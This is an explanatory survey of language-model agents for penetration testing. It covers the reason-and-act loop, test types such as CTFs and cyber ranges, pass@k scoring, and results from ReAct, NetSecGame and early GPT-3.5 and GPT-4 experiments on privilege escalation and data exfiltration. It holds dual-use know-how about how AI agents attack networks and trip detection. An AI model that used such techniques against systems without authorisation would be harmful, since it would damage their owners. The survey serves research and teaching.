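# Language-model agents for offensive cybersecurity: how the reason-and-act loop works and where it fails

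## Penetration testing and the language-model agent

A language-model agent for offensive cybersecurity is a program that attacks computer systems, using a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to choose each step. The model reads a text account of the target's responses so far, writes out its reasoning and picks an action. Ordinary software runs the action and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the agent succeeds, ends the attempt or reaches a set limit. Most published agents automate penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses before a hostile attacker does.

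The appeal of agents for penetration testing is largely economic. Tests depend on scarce specialists, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, put the typical price of a full test at between 2,500 and 50,000 US dollars. Testers complete about 71% of projects within a single week, so the client gets a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. An agent could in principle test all year round. Criminals could also use one, which is partly why government institutes now measure what these systems can do.

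### The phases of a test

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still a common reference for penetration testing. It describes a penetration test as an exercise in which testers copy the methods of real attackers to find ways past a system's protections. The testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws or careless settings that an attacker can use. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers agree on rules and goals with the client and get management's approval before anyone touches the target. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases.

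Practitioners usually divide the technical middle of a penetration test into smaller phases. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as reconnaissance, enumeration, exploitation and post-exploitation ("LLM" stands for large language model).

In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information before trying to break in, such as the names and addresses of the machines, or hosts, on the target network and sometimes who works there. In enumeration, the tester then identifies the services on each host, which are programs that answer requests from the network, such as a web server or a remote login. The tester checks each service and its version against public databases of known vulnerabilities and against personal experience.

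Exploitation confirms a suspected weakness by using it to gain unauthorized access or control. Many such weaknesses are ordinary, such as a default setting that nobody changed or a web application that puts a visitor's input into a database query without checking it, so that the input can alter the query (SQL injection).

The first successful exploit often gives the tester little, perhaps an ordinary user's account on an unimportant machine. The work that follows is called post-exploitation. In privilege escalation, the tester turns limited rights on a host into an administrator's rights. In lateral movement, the tester uses one captured host to reach others, often with credentials (passwords or keys) found on the first. According to NIST, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one alone.

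### Why the work runs as a loop

NIST's diagram of the four phases has an arrow from attack back to discovery. If an exploit fails, the tester tries another vulnerability. If it succeeds, the tester can see previously hidden parts of the network and has to explore those too.

A penetration tester never sees the whole system. Peng and colleagues distinguish white-box tests, in which the tester has the source code and design documents, from black-box tests, in which the tester knows only what the system shows to outsiders. Grey-box tests fall in between. Their study of agents covers only black-box tests, where they regard uncertainty as the central difficulty. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (2026) describes how some researchers formalize this uncertainty by treating reconnaissance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under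 uncertainty. In this model, the true state of the world changes with each action, but the decision-maker receives only partial signals of that state and must choose based on them.

Under these conditions, a tester soon has to revise the initial plan. A version number can make one known vulnerability likely and rule out twenty others. A password found on the fourth host can make a login page on the first worth revisiting. Deng and colleagues describe the search as breadth-first and then depth-first. The tester surveys everything exposed to attack, then follows one promising path in depth. Deciding when to switch is hard, because committing too early can mean missing an easier way in, and surveying for too long can mean never attacking anything. Human testers decide mostly by intuition, which comes from experience and is difficult to write down as rules.

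A vulnerability scanner, an older form of automation, sends a fixed series of probes, compares the responses with the signatures of known vulnerabilities and lists the matches. Scanning is fast, repeatable and still useful, but NIST points out that it mainly finds surface vulnerabilities, which exist in isolation. A scanner can rate several weaknesses as low-risk individually and miss that an attacker could combine them to break into the system. Scanners also report many vulnerabilities that are not there, because they check only whether a weakness might exist, while a penetration tester tries to exploit it to find out.

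After scanners and before agents, there were tools that combined scan results with a map of the network to work out likely routes of attack. These did more than follow a checklist, but *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) classes them as rule-based and dependent on human supervision. An analyst still had to interpret the output. A language model connected to tools can take over that work because it can read an unfamiliar error message or a page of source code and choose the next action accordingly. The agent can still run scanners as one of its tools.

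### The parts of an agent

Researchers often describe agents in terms of perceiving, reasoning and acting. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential version with three components, called brain, perception and action, and contrasts such agents with earlier ones that relied on predefined rules. A security agent perceives the text that comes back after an action, known as an observation. The model reasons by writing about the observation and acts by requesting to run a tool. The ReAct method of 2022, in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions, gave this cycle its usual form.

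A working agent has five parts, all present in the simplest agent that Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built for *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. The model makes the decisions. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for running short programs. The history, which the researchers call a scratchpad, collects the reasoning, actions and observations so far. The scaffold is the software around the model that executes the actions, stores the history and feeds it back to the model. The stopping rule ends the run when the agent reports success, declares the task unsolvable or reaches 50 rounds.

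A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This is measured in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Security tools produce a lot of output, so Bouchari and colleagues have the agent summarise its earlier findings when the history grows too long. Researchers read the trace, the full record of a run's steps in order, to see what went wrong.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a widely used set of security tasks, write the loop as three operations. At step $t$ the model takes its memory $m_t$ and produces a response $r_t$ containing an action $a_t$. The scaffold executes the action on the environment, whose state was $s_{t-1}$. This yields a new state $s_t$ and an observation $o_t$, and the memory is then brought up to date:

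$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The state $s$ does not appear in the first line because the model acts on its memory alone. Its only information about the target comes from past observations stored there, so it matters what the scaffold keeps. The memory in *Cybench* holds the original instructions and the last three responses and observations. A password that appears at the second step is gone by the sixth unless the model has since repeated it in its own notes.

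Between 2023 and early 2026, developers also built more complex scaffolds with planners, longer-term memory and teams of cooperating agents, but disagreed about how much these additions helped.

### Three kinds of test

Commercial penetration tests produce confidential reports about private systems, so researchers can rarely use them to evaluate an agent. Instead, they rely on three main kinds of artificial target.

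Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are security puzzles borrowed from competitions. The solver proves they got into the target by recovering a secret string, the flag. One *Cybench* task presents a login page that asks for a one-time password. The intended solution uses a username and password exposed in the task's files and a bug in the code that checks the one-time password. The score is 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else, which is easy to mark but loses a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide each task into smaller questions. In a sample run on the login task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions, including the flag, but could not name the file that contained the bug.

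CTFs test skill in particular techniques, and their difficulty varies widely. The fastest human teams needed two minutes for the easiest *Cybench* task and almost 25 hours for the hardest, so an average score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. CTFs leave out most of the other work in a penetration test. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that in a CTF somebody has already identified the target, a vulnerability certainly exists and no one is defending. A real system may have no exploitable vulnerability, and an agent that has only encountered solvable puzzles has never had to reach that conclusion.

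In the next kind of test, researchers recreate real vulnerabilities in a laboratory. They take entries from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, and install the affected software on an isolated machine. Often they treat the flaw as a one-day vulnerability, one that is public but not yet patched by the target's owner. They may give the agent the public description, which tests whether it can exploit a known flaw, or withhold the description, which also tests whether it can find the flaw.

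These tests use flaws from real products, which puzzles often do not, but the selection is skewed toward flaws that are easier to recreate. Closed-source flaws usually become public only after the maker has fixed them, and outsiders then struggle to recreate the vulnerable version. Even open-source flaws can be hard to recreate when the published description is vague. Peng and colleagues argue that the results cannot support conclusions about planning a whole attack, because each target is usually a single prepared flaw.

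Cyber ranges address that gap. A range is a simulated network of several machines that the agent has to work through, remembering which credentials open which host. The GOAD range has five Windows machines, while the environments built for the Incalmo system have 25 to 50 hosts each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI started with adapted public CTFs and then moved to ranges. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said it made the change because the CTFs lacked realism, were limited in complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

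The last of these has proved hard to fix. Ghanem described ranges that included defensive tools, but more than a year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model, still listed active defenders and defensive tooling among the things the institute's ranges lacked. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Ranges are expensive to build, so agents are compared on only a few of them.

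In all three kinds of test, a correct answer can come from memory, because the public text that language models learn from may include published solutions to the task. Test-makers try to prevent this by commissioning new challenges, choosing recent ones or keeping solutions private. Peng and colleagues judge that these measures reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Counting successes with pass@k

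Language models are partly random, and the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers therefore run each task several times and often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard way of estimating it, for code-writing models, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Run a task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. Then

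$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that a random group contains at least one. Averaging over tasks gives the score for the whole test. Substituting the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ into $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$ would be simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that this consistently gives values that are too low.

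The choice of *k* has a large effect on the reported success rate. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a system that succeeds on 25% of single attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A reader who sees only the second figure could easily think the system is reliable.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory by wiping the agent's history and restoring the target before every run. An attacker cannot reset a real network this way, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lock an account. A high pass@10 is therefore weaker evidence about an attack on a live, monitored system than about one on an unmonitored test machine.

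Bouchari and colleagues show that agents with the same pass@3 can differ in how consistently they succeed. They ran three scaffolds of increasing complexity, all with OpenAI's GPT-5, three times each on 30 web challenges. Every scaffold solved 19 challenges at least once, so pass@3 was 63% for all of them. But the simplest solved only 12 challenges in all three runs, and the most complex solved 16. A study reported by He and colleagues repeated one attack scenario 100 times with each of five agents. The agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 85%, so a single run of any of them could also easily have misled.

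Figures like these don't show how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, or why runs fail. When Bouchari and colleagues kept the simplest scaffold and replaced the older GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the number of challenges solved at least once rose from 9 to 19. This suggests that the model contributes substantially, although 30 web puzzles are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Some runs fail because the agent lacks a tool or misuses one, which calls for better engineering. But Deng and colleagues argue that better tools will not help when an agent has every tool it needs and still forgets what it has found or uses its whole allowance on a dead end.

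## 2022: interleaving reasoning with action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its usual form, though it tested the method on trivia questions, a text game about housework and a simulated online shop rather than on security tasks. The method, whose name is short for reasoning and acting, puts a language model's reasoning and actions into a single stream of text. Researchers had mostly studied the two abilities separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows a model a few worked answers with their intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps. It cannot look anything up, so one invented fact can spoil the rest of the answer. Other systems let a model choose actions, such as clicks in a web browser, but did not have it reason in words about its goal.

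### Thoughts as actions

The method starts from a standard description of an agent. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that the environment accepts. It bases the choice on its context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent chooses each action using a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives the probability of each action in the context $c_t$. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy and the context is the text the model reads. The context serves the same purpose as the memory $m_t$ in *Cybench*, except that $c_t$ keeps all the earlier steps, while the *Cybench* agent drops the older ones.

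Sometimes the right action depends on the context in a way that takes several steps to work out. In one of the household games, an agent without written reasoning fails to register that a sink does not contain the pepper shaker it needs, and it keeps attempting impossible actions. ReAct deals with this by enlarging the set of actions:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is language, meaning any text that the model might write. Yao and colleagues call an action from $\mathcal{L}$ a thought. The environment never receives it, so nothing there changes and no observation comes back. Only the context changes:

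$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The model then chooses its next action using $c_{t+1}$ instead of $c_t$. A thought adds no new information about the outside world, but it can plainly state something that is easy to miss in a long history, just before the next choice. The model might use a thought to split a goal into parts, pick out the one useful line of an observation, note which parts are finished or change the plan after a surprise. A mistaken thought also stays in the context, where it can influence later choices.

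Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, an agent starting from scratch could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and left it unchanged in their main experiments. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, which people made by solving tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action. In the game and the shop, which can take many more actions, thoughts were sparse and the model decided when to write one.

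### The original results

The game, ALFWorld, takes place in a simulated house. A player might have to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp, and there can be more than 50 places to search. Yao and colleagues tested six versions of their prompt on 134 games. The best version succeeded in 71% of games, the worst in 48%, and the average was 57%. BUTLER, an agent that had learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, reached 37% at best. The often-quoted gain of 34 percentage points is the difference between the best prompt's result and BUTLER's best result.

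That gap is between two very different systems, so it is weak evidence of what the thoughts contribute. A more direct test deletes the thoughts from the worked examples and leaves the actions in place. The best such trial succeeded in 45% of games, 26 points below the best with thoughts. The kind of thought also mattered, since the best result was 53% when Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to describing the surroundings and the current subgoal.

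In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a written request, choosing from 1.18 million real items. ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for prompting with actions alone. An agent trained by imitation did so in 29.1%. Adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error, left that figure about the same, at 28.7%. Human experts reached 59.6%.

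ReAct did less well on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. The agent could search for an article, look up a phrase in it or give an answer. ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, against 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone, which relied on the model's memory without access to Wikipedia. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, ReAct beat reasoning alone by 60.9% to 56.3%. The best method on HotpotQA scored 35.1%. It started with ReAct and, if there was no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among many separate chains of thought.

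To see why ReAct struggled, Yao and colleagues read 50 successful and 50 failed HotpotQA runs by each method. Invented facts or steps caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In some of ReAct's reasoning errors, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The researchers suspected this happened because the model always generated the most probable next token. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding a new approach. In most of ReAct's remaining failures, the answer was right but did not match the official wording.

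This trade-off seems to suit penetration testing. A model may remember enough about films to answer a quiz question, but it has to inspect a private network to learn what is there. However, security agents that use the method share its weaknesses and still get stuck repeating themselves. Yao and colleagues also warned that connecting a model to an outside environment could lead to harmful actions, and they limited their own agent to Wikipedia and WebShop, where it could not edit pages or make real purchases.

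### The dispute over worked examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati of Arizona State University challenged the explanation for these gains in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that the models were mostly imitating worked examples that closely resembled the test. ALFWorld has six types of task, and in the original experiments both examples always came from the same type as the test, so a model that had to heat something had just read two solved games about heating something.

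A year later, the same team extended the work in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adding WebShop, more models and a comparison with acting alone. They varied the worked examples but kept the test tasks the same. The table shows some of their success rates on ALFWorld, in percent. They tested the GPT-3.5 models on 134 games and the other two models on 60.

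| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning in one opening thought | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts with no relevant content | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
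| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for imitation. The task types share most of their actions, since heating an object also involves finding it, picking it up and putting it somewhere. Yet every model's success rate fell below 7% when both examples came from another task type. In a further experiment, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples involved putting one object in a place and the task involved two. Renaming things, so that a cabinet in the examples became a cupboard, reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to almost zero but made little difference to GPT-3.5 Instruct.

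The case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. All three OpenAI models did better when the examples put all their reasoning at the start, which suggests that alternating thoughts and actions was unnecessary in this game. But ALFWorld is unusually easy to plan for. A player can decide at the outset to search each place in turn, take the object and carry it to its destination. Bhambri and colleagues note that the reasoning could be moved to the start only because the house does not change in unexpected ways. A penetration tester cannot write such a plan before finding out what is on the network.

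The effect of a thought's content also varied by model. Replacing the thought with an irrelevant instruction to take a deep breath made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%. Opus did better with ordinary thoughts than with none, while GPT-4 did far worse with them. The claim that thoughts contribute almost nothing therefore holds for only some of these models.

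Some of the failures had more to do with the scaffold than with reasoning. The newer GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it surrounded its actions with explanations, and the scaffold accepted only the bare action. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to make the scaffold more tolerant for one model, which was fair to the others, but a different scaffold might have given GPT-4o a very different score.

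The WebShop results are weak evidence because the scores were so near zero that differences between prompts mean very little. No model exceeded 8% with any prompt, compared with 40% in the 2022 paper. Bhambri and colleagues did not have the original test requests, and they suggest that their random sample resembled the worked examples less closely, which fits their argument.

### From prompting to training

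The 2022 method was designed for a model that had learned mainly to continue text. It needed worked examples in the prompt to show it what a thought looked like and when to stop thinking and act. Bhambri and colleagues noticed that their models wrote no thoughts unless the examples contained some. Developers have since trained much of this behaviour into models, often with reinforcement learning, so that they reason before answering and request tools in a fixed format that software can read.

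The ReAct paper gave early evidence that training would help. On the two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After Yao and colleagues trained these models further on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached the right answer, ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the full-sized one.

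As a result, people now use the name ReAct mostly for the loop rather than the original style of prompt. A current agent can often work from a description of the task and its tools, without a solved example of the same kind. This answers much of the 2024 criticism, but perhaps not all of it. The model may still be relying on similar tasks it practised on during training, which outsiders cannot easily check.

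Agents can also write a sensible thought and then fail to act on it. In the ALFWorld experiments, GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid action, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 80%. A more recent experiment on a simulated network shows that better models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. A thought in a trace is useful but inconclusive evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

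### A worked run in NetSecGame

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues, 2023) introduced NetSecGame, a simulated network for testing attacking agents. Its developers, the Prague research group Stratosphere IPS, describe it in *NetSecGame* as an environment where attackers and defenders can learn through reinforcement learning. The simulation leaves out nearly all technical detail, which makes it convenient for observing the reason-and-act loop.

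The attacker in this game has five actions. ScanNetwork looks for hosts on a network, and FindServices lists the services on a host. ExploitService uses a service to gain control of its host. FindData searches a host for data, and ExfiltrateData copies data from one controlled host to another. An exploit is a single request in which the agent names a target and a service, and the simulator determines whether the attempt works.

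*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 11 hosts. Five are staff computers, or clients, on one internal network, five are on a server network, and the last is an outside machine that belongs to the attacker. A firewall allows the clients to reach only three of the servers. The game begins after the initial break-in, with the attacker in control of one client. To win, the attacker must copy a particular piece of data to the outside machine within 100 steps.

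Even this small network has a huge number of possible states. Each host can be unknown, known or controlled. There are also 13 services, 5 pieces of data, 4 networks and 20 blocked connections that the agent may or may not have discovered. This gives approximately

$$|S| \approx 3^{11} \times 2^{13+5+4+20} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{17}$$

The number of possible actions is much smaller. With $N = 11$ hosts, $M = 4$ networks, $S = 13$ services and $D = 5$ pieces of data, it is

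$$NM + 2N^2 + NS + N^2D = 1{,}034$$

More than half of these, 605, copy a piece of data from one host to another. Few actions are available at any one time, because the agent can use only hosts, services and data that it has already found. Lukáš and colleagues assume between 10 and 100 valid actions in a typical state.

The following run is invented but follows the game's rules. The last column shows a running count of what the agent has found. The agent starts with two known hosts and controls both.

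| Turn | Observation | Thought | Action | Knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent controls Client 1 and the outside machine. It knows that a server network exists. | The data is probably on a server, so find out which servers Client 1 can reach. | ScanNetwork, from Client 1 to the server network | 5 hosts known, 2 controlled |
| 2 | Servers A, B and C respond. | An exploit needs a known service. Begin with Server A. | FindServices, from Client 1 to Server A | 5 hosts known, 2 controlled, 1 service |
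| 3 | Server A shares files. | Shared files may include the target data. | ExploitService, from Client 1 to the file service on Server A | No change |
| 4 | Nothing new has appeared, and Server A is still not under control. | The request was valid and may have failed by chance. Try once more, then move to Server B. | ExploitService, as before | 5 hosts known, 3 controlled, 1 service |
| 5 | Server A is now under control. | Search it before attacking anything else. | FindData, on Server A | 5 hosts known, 3 controlled, 1 service, 1 piece of data |
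| 6 | Server A holds the target data. | The agent controls both ends, so copying should be possible. | ExfiltrateData, from Server A to the outside machine | Target data on the outside machine; the agent wins |

The order of the actions follows from the rules. An agent must find a service before exploiting it, and Stratosphere IPS specify that data can move only between hosts that the attacker controls. The thoughts help the model choose a useful action from those the rules allow, such as searching Server A in turn 5 instead of going on to attack Server B.

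Turn 3 shows why the distinction between context and environment matters. The failed exploit does not change the simulated network, so an agent that saw only the network's current state would have no reason to choose differently. However, the context now includes the failed attempt, and the agent uses this in its turn 4 thought to set a limit on further attempts.

It is hard for an agent to decide when to give up on an exploit, because the game can give each action a chance of failing to simulate lost network traffic and similar problems. A second attempt may therefore be sensible, but an agent making its tenth is probably stuck. In the 2023 version, Rigaki and colleagues did not tell the agent when an action had failed, so it had to notice that its knowledge had not grown.

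Repeating actions can also expose the attacker. The 2023 version has an optional defender that sees the whole network and may detect an attacker that uses one type of action too often. It always detects an attacker that repeats the same exploit or data search beyond a set limit. The best language-model agents won every game without the defender, but with it they won 80% in the easier scenario and 50% in the hardest. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early sign of how much an agent's performance depends on the model.

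### Changing the network's addresses

To test how agents handle a change of addresses, Lukáš and colleagues made six versions of the 11-host network that differed only in the numerical addresses of the hosts and networks. Agents that needed training learned on five versions and were then tested on the sixth. The same attack works on all six, so a person who understood the game would have little trouble with the change.

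Among the trained agents, DQN and DDQN use neural networks to estimate the long-term value of each possible action. MAML and Reptile use meta-learning: they learn a starting point from which they can adapt quickly, so Lukáš and colleagues let them practise on the sixth network before the test. Conceptual Q-learning replaces addresses with descriptions of a host's role, such as "a controlled host with a certain service".

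The ReAct agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had no training in the game. Its prompt contained the rules, the current state, examples of valid actions and the last ten actions with their results. At each step the model analysed the situation, then chose an action. A hybrid called LLM-BERT kept the analysis step but left the choice of action to much smaller models trained on the ReAct agent's runs.

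| Agent | Training games | Games won on the sixth network | Average steps per game | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 6% | 98 | Low |
| DQN (better of two versions) | 5,000 | 3% | 98 | Low |
| DDQN with a text encoder | Not stated | 0% | 100 | Medium |
| Reptile | 100,000 | 3% | 99 | Medium |
| MAML | 100,000 | 40% | 85 | Medium to high |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 331,000 | 66% | 67 | Low to medium |
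| LLM-BERT | None of its own; learned from ReAct runs | 52% | 58 | High |
| ReAct | None | 95% | 31 | High |

ReAct won 250 of its 263 games and was the fastest, needing about 28 steps per win. Lukáš and colleagues give its success rate as 95% plus or minus 22 points. The 22 points is the standard deviation of any yes-or-no result with a 95% chance of yes, so it isn't evidence of the instability they infer from it. With this many games, the uncertainty in the average is only a few points.

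A better reason for caution is that the test used only one new set of addresses. The ReAct agent had not trained on any of the six versions, yet its success rate varied substantially across the other five, so the one used in the test may have been favourable. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that new addresses can change the order in which the model receives the available actions, and so which ones it attends to first.

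It is less clear why the other agents failed. DDQN's text encoder placed situations far apart even when only their addresses differed, which would explain its score of zero. However, the study gives DDQN's score on the networks it had trained on as 100% in one passage and zero in another, so the size of its decline is unknown. The two versions of DQN won about 25% and 35% of games when they trained and tested on the same network, but only 2% to 3% on the new one. Memorised addresses cannot fully explain that drop, because DQN's input consisted of 12 general features, such as the number of services on a host, and never included the addresses directly.

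Conceptual Q-learning shows that a language model is not essential. Once the researchers had removed the addresses by hand, this simple learning method won two-thirds of its games. But it needed 331,000 training games and rules written by people who understood networks, whereas the language model already had relevant knowledge from its earlier training. Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge that the agents did not have equal computing power or help. Their results compare complete systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning in words.

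LLM-BERT comes closest to separating the reasoning from the acting. The same language model analysed the situation, but smaller models chose the actions. It won only 52% of its games, so a good analysis was evidently not enough. However, the smaller models had limited training data, so it is hard to know how much of the drop in performance came from splitting the work and how much from their lack of ability.

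ReAct's advantage depended on calling a large model with a long prompt at every step. Lukáš and colleagues rated its running cost as high and that of DQN as low, but they did not measure time, tokens or money. For a single unfamiliar network, avoiding hundreds of thousands of training games could easily justify the higher running cost. An organisation that constantly tested similar networks might prefer an agent that needed more computation to train but less to run.

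Twelve of ReAct's 13 defeats came from the interface between the model and the game, where the agent used up its allowance of invalid actions after an average of 96 steps. In the other, it reached the 100-step limit. The agent also repeated itself more in lost games than in won ones, even though its last ten actions and their results were in the prompt. Lukáš and colleagues recommend that developers keep better track of the game's state and add explicit controls on repetition, both of which the scaffold would handle. Their test had no active defender, so a loop only wasted time, whereas the defender in the 2023 version could have ended the game much sooner.

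## 2023 and 2024: a plain loop with stronger models

In 2023, researchers began connecting language models to real command lines on test machines, where an agent can type anything and must interpret whatever comes back. Most of their loops were about as simple as those in the ReAct experiments. By the end of 2024, similar loops were solving most of a set of puzzles; a year earlier, an agent had solved fewer than half of them. Better models explain much of that rise, but small repairs to the scaffold and extra attempts also contributed, and the headline figures often combine these effects. The scores are now out of date, but several of the experiments changed only the model or only the scaffold, and those comparisons are still useful.

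### GPT-3.5 on a vulnerable machine

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) asked whether a language model could act as a sparring partner for penetration testers, offering other ideas when a tester is stuck. They first had two general-purpose agents plan attacks, one of them on a real company that had given its approval. The agents produced realistic plans but did not carry them out. In the second experiment, Happe and Cito connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a target through a script that carried out the model's suggestions.

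The target was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, which its makers had deliberately left vulnerable for practice. The agent started with an ordinary user's account and tried to gain access to the root account, which has full control of a Linux system. The experiment therefore tested only privilege escalation, not finding the machine or breaking into it.

In each round, the script described the goal to the model and asked for one command. It ran the command on the virtual machine and put the output into the next request. It then made a second request, asking the model to list any weaknesses that the command and its output suggested, with an example of how to test each one. This gave the agent more attacks to try. The model wrote this analysis after each observation, whereas a ReAct agent writes a thought before it acts. The agent's only memory was the output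 of its earlier commands, up to the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens.

This was enough for the agent to gain root access routinely. It usually listed the programs an ordinary user could run with administrator rights, then misused one of them. Once it had the list, the model consistently proposed attacks that fitted it, which Happe and Cito saw as a sign that it was connecting causes and effects. It proposed other attacks, such as a well-known older Linux exploit, without first checking anything about the machine, and these probably came from its training. The model rarely made things up, but in one run it tried to download a standard checking tool from an address that did not exist.

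The commands, their order and the weaknesses found varied from run to run, and the results converged only over long runs or when the researchers combined many runs. Happe and Cito thought this happened because the model fixated on one detail of the system at a time. They noted that human testers do this too, though less as they gain experience. A conventional checking tool works through a fixed list, so it doesn't have this problem.

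The agent was also weak at attacks that needed several connected steps. It would search for a certain type of risky program, receive a list and then do nothing with it. The researchers could not tell whether the model or their script caused this, and either is plausible given how little memory the agent had.

The target limits what the successes show. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a review of 19 papers, Happe and Cito (2025) explained that they had stopped using that machine because it contained several vulnerabilities at once and the models always took the same easy routes. Their next test had a separate virtual machine for each class of vulnerability, so one technique would not work on all of them. PentestGPT, which appeared three weeks after the GPT-3.5 experiment, kept a person in the loop.

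### GPT-4 and InterCode-CTF

Testing on a single machine cannot give a meaningful success rate. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger set of tasks, InterCode-CTF, with 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Each puzzle has its own isolated environment with the files the solver needs. The Princeton group included Shunyu Yao, who led the ReAct paper.

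GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), the workshop paper that reported this result, concluded that language agents had basic security knowledge but could not carry out tasks with several steps without further help. That conclusion was too strong as a claim about models, because the same puzzles later proved much easier for agents with better scaffolds.

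*InterCode* mostly covers ordinary programming, and its results show how much it helps a model to see the effects of its actions. GPT-4 succeeded on 9.1% of database-query tasks when it had a single try, and on 73.7% when it had up to ten turns and could see the output of each query. In the same loop, GPT-3.5 reached 47.3% and the open model Vicuna-13B only 6.3%. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was much smaller on command-line tasks, at 48.5% to 46.5%.

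Having the model write out its thoughts did not help on every kind of task. With GPT-3.5, switching from the basic loop to ReAct raised the success rate on database tasks from 47.3% to 58.7%, but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. Part of that drop may come from how the runs ended. The basic loop stopped as soon as the agent produced a correct answer, whereas a ReAct agent had to decide for itself when it had finished and could stop too early.

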